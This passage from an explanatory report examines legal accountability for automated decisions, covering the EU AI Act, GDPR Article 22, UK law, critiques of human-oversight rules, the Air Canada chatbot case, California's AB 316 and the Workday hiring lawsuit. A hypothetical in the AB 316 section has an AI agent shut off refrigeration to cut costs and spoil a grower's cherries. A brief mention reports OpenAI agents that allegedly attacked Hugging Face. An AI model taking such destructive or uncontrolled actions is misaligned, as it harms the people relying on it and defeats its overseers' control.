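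The first three abilities concern what the reviewer knows, and the last two concern what she can do. These two groups roughly match the two conditions that Faas and colleagues tested with their drone overseers. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A bank could train its loan officers well, give them an override button and then assign each 2,000 applications a day. Whether that would count as effective oversight would depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively".

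None of this was binding on credit scoring in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules about a week before they were due to apply. It took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring and human oversight among the matters postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It says the delay is meant to give time to prepare technical standards, guidelines and national authorities. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), which represents leasing companies.

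The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency duties generally still applied from 2 August 2026 despite the omnibus's postponements. The omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement and made it easier to process personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, which took effect on 2 December. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR in place, apart from a few provisions on data processing. A consumer refused credit by software can therefore still rely on Article 22 and the two rulings. In a separate package in November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 itself to let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the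 decision.

A European version of PxDx would probably fall outside Article 14 of the AI Act even after 2027. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, and its high-risk list covers health insurance pricing and risk assessment but not claims handling. Cigna's insistence that PxDx involves no AI would matter much more under the AI Act than under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to automated processing of any kind.

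The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. Earlier guidance from European regulators on Article 22 said that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which someone who clicks through 50 denials in ten seconds could not do.

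But the consequences of failing are milder in the UK than in the EU. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. The company must inform the person affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender has less reason to employ someone merely to sign, because it can openly automate the decision and offer a review to anyone who asks. This is more honest than a token signature, but it protects few people if only one in twenty asks.

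### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Rules like these may also make bad systems look acceptable. Green (2022) argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after reviewing 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that all of them depend on abilities people mostly lack. Research shows that people tend to defer to automated advice, and that when they override it, they often make the result less accurate or less fair. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. They let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will be watching it, and then let the agency and its supplier blame that person when it fails.

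Cigna's system fits the first part of this argument well. Doctors signed the denials because the law required a doctor's decision, and their signatures made code-matching look like medical judgement. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the team thought the scheme might be in a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers approved it. However, the same legal requirement also gave patients a basis for their current lawsuit. Without it, Cigna could have dropped the doctors, and Drozd would have had no broken promise of medical review to consider.

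Green's evidence also leaves open the possibility that people can sometimes check such decisions. The outside doctor who reversed van Terheyden's denial had time, the full file and no pressure from an employer. One case proves little, particularly as Cigna's own second reviewer got it wrong, but the reversal suggests that the conditions of review matter as much as the limits of human attention.

As a remedy, Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. A public agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. This puts the burden on those who choose the system, before it has harmed anyone. Green's proposal does not cover private companies, for which a regulator would have to take the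 public's place. Utah's prescription trial had something like an advance justification, but the office that assessed the plan had also promoted it. An agency could also use the requirement to protect an old procedure that works worse than the software, unless it had to justify the old procedure too.

A second response is to keep human oversight but test whether it works. Gaube and colleagues would judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. People may take over when the system fails, they may detect its errors, or people and system together may do better than either alone. The last of these is hard to reach, because a reviewer also makes mistakes. Let q be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly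 reverses. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f

and she reduces errors only if qd is greater than (1 − q)f. Suppose a credit system gets 50 of every 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of these fixes 20. If she also reverses 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 28 new errors and leaves the bank with more mistakes than before. To do any good, she would have to reverse no more than about 2% of the correct decisions. (This treats all errors as equally harmful, and a bank might reasonably give more weight to wrongful refusals.)

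None of the laws described here requires a company to measure d or f, although doing so would not be very expensive. Cigna could have drawn 1,000 denials at random and asked independent doctors to spend five minutes on each with the full file. If 5% had proved wrong, the company could have estimated that between about 11,000 and 19,000 of the 300,000 denials were mistaken. The check would have taken about 83 hours, which is less time than its doctors reportedly spent signing the denials.

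## The defence that the AI acted on its own

Cigna maintains that its doctors made the decisions. A company whose software deals with customers directly cannot use that defence, but it might argue that the software acted independently and that nobody at the company should answer for it. This argument has had little success so far, and companies have done better by arguing that another person or firm was at fault.

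### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount on 17 November. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada offered only a $200 coupon.

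Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known version of the argument is therefore the tribunal's paraphrase. The airline's actual argument was broader, since it would also have freed the company from responsibility for its human staff.

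Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, and did not have to check one part against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

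The decision carries little weight as precedent because the tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and its rulings do not bind courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The reasoning is thinnest on carelessness, which Moffatt had to prove. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no evidence of testing or maintenance to assess. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly against its fare rules would have presented a harder case.

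### What California's statute bars

California has since barred this defence by law. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule applies to the company that built a model, a firm that adapted it, and the business or person that used it. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That would cover the refund agent but probably not a twenty-line script, which hardly anyone would claim had acted on its own.

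Defendants keep their other defences, and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. The analysis also sets out the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 adds no new duty to this rule, so a plaintiff must still prove carelessness, a defective product or some other legal wrong. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

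Suppose a grower keeps $100,000 worth of cherries in a commercial cold store in Fresno. An AI agent runs the refrigeration, and growers can send it instructions. One night it turns off the cooling to save electricity, and the cherries spoil. The developer had seen the agent do this in tests and had warned nobody. The cold store had disabled the alarm that would have woken its engineer. The grower had told the agent to keep costs down and had ignored a message asking him to confirm the temperature. He sues both companies, and a jury could reach any of these findings (the percentages are invented):

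| Who was careless | Developer's share | Cold store's share | Grower's share | Grower receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% | $80,000 |
| The cold store and the grower | 0% | 70% | 30% | $70,000 |
| Neither company | 0% | 0% | – | $0 |

Whatever the jury finds, AB 316 prevents both companies from arguing that the agent caused the loss by itself. The agent presumably cannot have a share of the fault either, because the statute mentions only the fault of a "person or entity". But AB 316 does not help the jury choose between the three rows, so the jury must still decide whether a reasonable developer would have warned its customers and whether the engineer would have woken up in time. The storage contract may limit what the grower can claim, and another contract may make the developer reimburse the cold store. AB 316 also allows arguments like Amazon's explanation of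 its outage as user error, which attributes the outage to a person.

Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines is no longer available as a complete defence, but a defendant can still use much of it as evidence about foreseeability. A developer that had never seen the agent turn off the cooling could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, which comes close to saying that the agent acted on its own. The result may depend on how specifically a court describes the danger. Any developer could foresee that an agent with instructions to save electricity might save too much, even if none could foresee that it would turn off this store's cooling on this particular night.

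California's lawsuit against OpenAI, over agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face, could become an early test. OpenAI could argue that AB 316 does not stop it from defending itself on the ground that it had lost control of the agents. The statute applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which here is the state, but the alleged attack was on Hugging Face.

Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Since October 2026, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that it used an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but does not have to. Mills calls Connecticut the first state to remove this defence, although California's broader law took effect nine months earlier.

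### When the vendor says its customers decided

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but did not sue any of the employers.

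The federal laws he relied on apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software performs that function. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor would not be an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

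Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers do not know this, so they do not intend to discriminate. If the vendor were not their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that agency liability exists to address this gap, and that otherwise companies could escape liability by saying they had handed hiring over to someone else, or to AI.

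Like the judge in the Cigna case, Lin was ruling only on allegations. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, but let him argue that the tools disadvantaged Black, older and disabled applicants, regardless of intent. The timing of the 1:50 a.m. rejection suggests that software sent it, but the software could have been applying an employer's own rule, such as rejecting everyone without a certain licence. A hundred rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a suitable applicant passed each screening one time in twenty (an invented rate), about six in every 1,000 people who applied for 100 jobs would fail every time by chance. Mobley will need to compare how often the software passes applicants from different groups.

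In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. The court refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal on part of the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

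On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to stop the plaintiffs from representing potentially millions of other applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at qualifications.

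In the November filings, Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", and says that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. AB 316 would not bar this defence, because Workday is blaming other people rather than its AI. But according to Mobley's complaint, Workday's website said the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The employers have the formal authority to hire, but the parties disagree about who makes the decisions in practice.

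In *Algorithm as Agent*, a *Stanford Law Review* essay, Chang proposes that the vendor of a tool that only recommends should count as an agent if recruiters are free to reject its recommendations but almost never do. This test resembles the European court's reasoning about SCHUFA's credit scores, and would tie liability to who decides in practice. Chang also points out that vendors and employers can decide by contract which of them eventually pays. An applicant who won would still get her money, but the company the court held responsible might not bear the cost.

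### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products without proof of carelessness. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

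Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. The preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unless national law provides otherwise, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove than a lack of foreseeability under California law, because it depends on the most advanced knowledge available rather than on what a reasonable developer would have expected.

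But the directive covers only certain harms to individuals, chiefly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or the grower, whose cherries were business property. It also does not cover discrimination, so an applicant in Mobley's position could not use it.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, including those against deployers. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI system's output, and could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Someone who loses money through a deployer's careless use of AI must therefore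 usually rely on national law to recover it. The GDPR may separately entitle her to an explanation of the decision, as it did the Austrian phone customer.

### What a payment leaves unanswered

Liability clearly serves some of the purposes of accountability. Moffatt got his money back without having to show which employee had made the mistake. A company that expects to pay for such mistakes also has a reason to prevent them, and the strength of that reason depends on how many people claim. If each mistake costs a customer L and a fraction c of customers recover their loss, the company expects to pay cL per mistake. With Moffatt's loss of C$650.88 and one customer in twenty claiming successfully (an invented figure), the airline would expect to pay about C$33 per mistake. Spending C$100 to prevent each mistake would benefit customers overall but cost the airline more than it saved, unless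 the airline also counted the bad publicity.

A claimant may win without the tribunal identifying the person who should have intervened. Somebody at Air Canada, or at a supplier, presumably had the job of making sure the chatbot's answers matched the airline's fare rules. The tribunal did not need to find out who, and the award does not show whether that person had the time or information to do the job properly.

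A fair reply is that holding organisations to account never achieved more than this. If a telephone agent had given Moffatt the same answer, the airline could have paid him without naming the agent, and dealt with the mistake internally. Most customers would not have cared who the agent was. Lin's 2024 order quotes an appeal court's earlier reasoning that an employer who has paid damages for an employee's discrimination "will quickly correct that employee's erroneous belief". A company that pays for its chatbot's mistakes has the same reason to correct the chatbot.

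This reply applies well to Air Canada, which controlled its website and told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. One update could protect every later customer, whereas correcting one telephone agent would help only the people she spoke to. The reply applies less well to an employer that uses a vendor's software. The appeal court relied on employers' close control over their staff, and Lin noted that Workday's customers allegedly lacked such control over its tools. These customers can switch off a feature or cancel the contract, but Chang argues that they cannot inspect the vendor's decision rules.

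When software replaces a recruiter, a court also loses a witness who could be asked under oath why an applicant was rejected. The court needs records instead, and Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, which Workday's lawyers had selected in order to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Six months later, Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the 15,000 people in the age claim, and that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it.

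The threat of liability may even give companies a reason to explain less. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies that use AI in hiring to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay confidential. A company that follows this advice may well fix a biased tool without the applicants it has already rejected ever learning of the bias.
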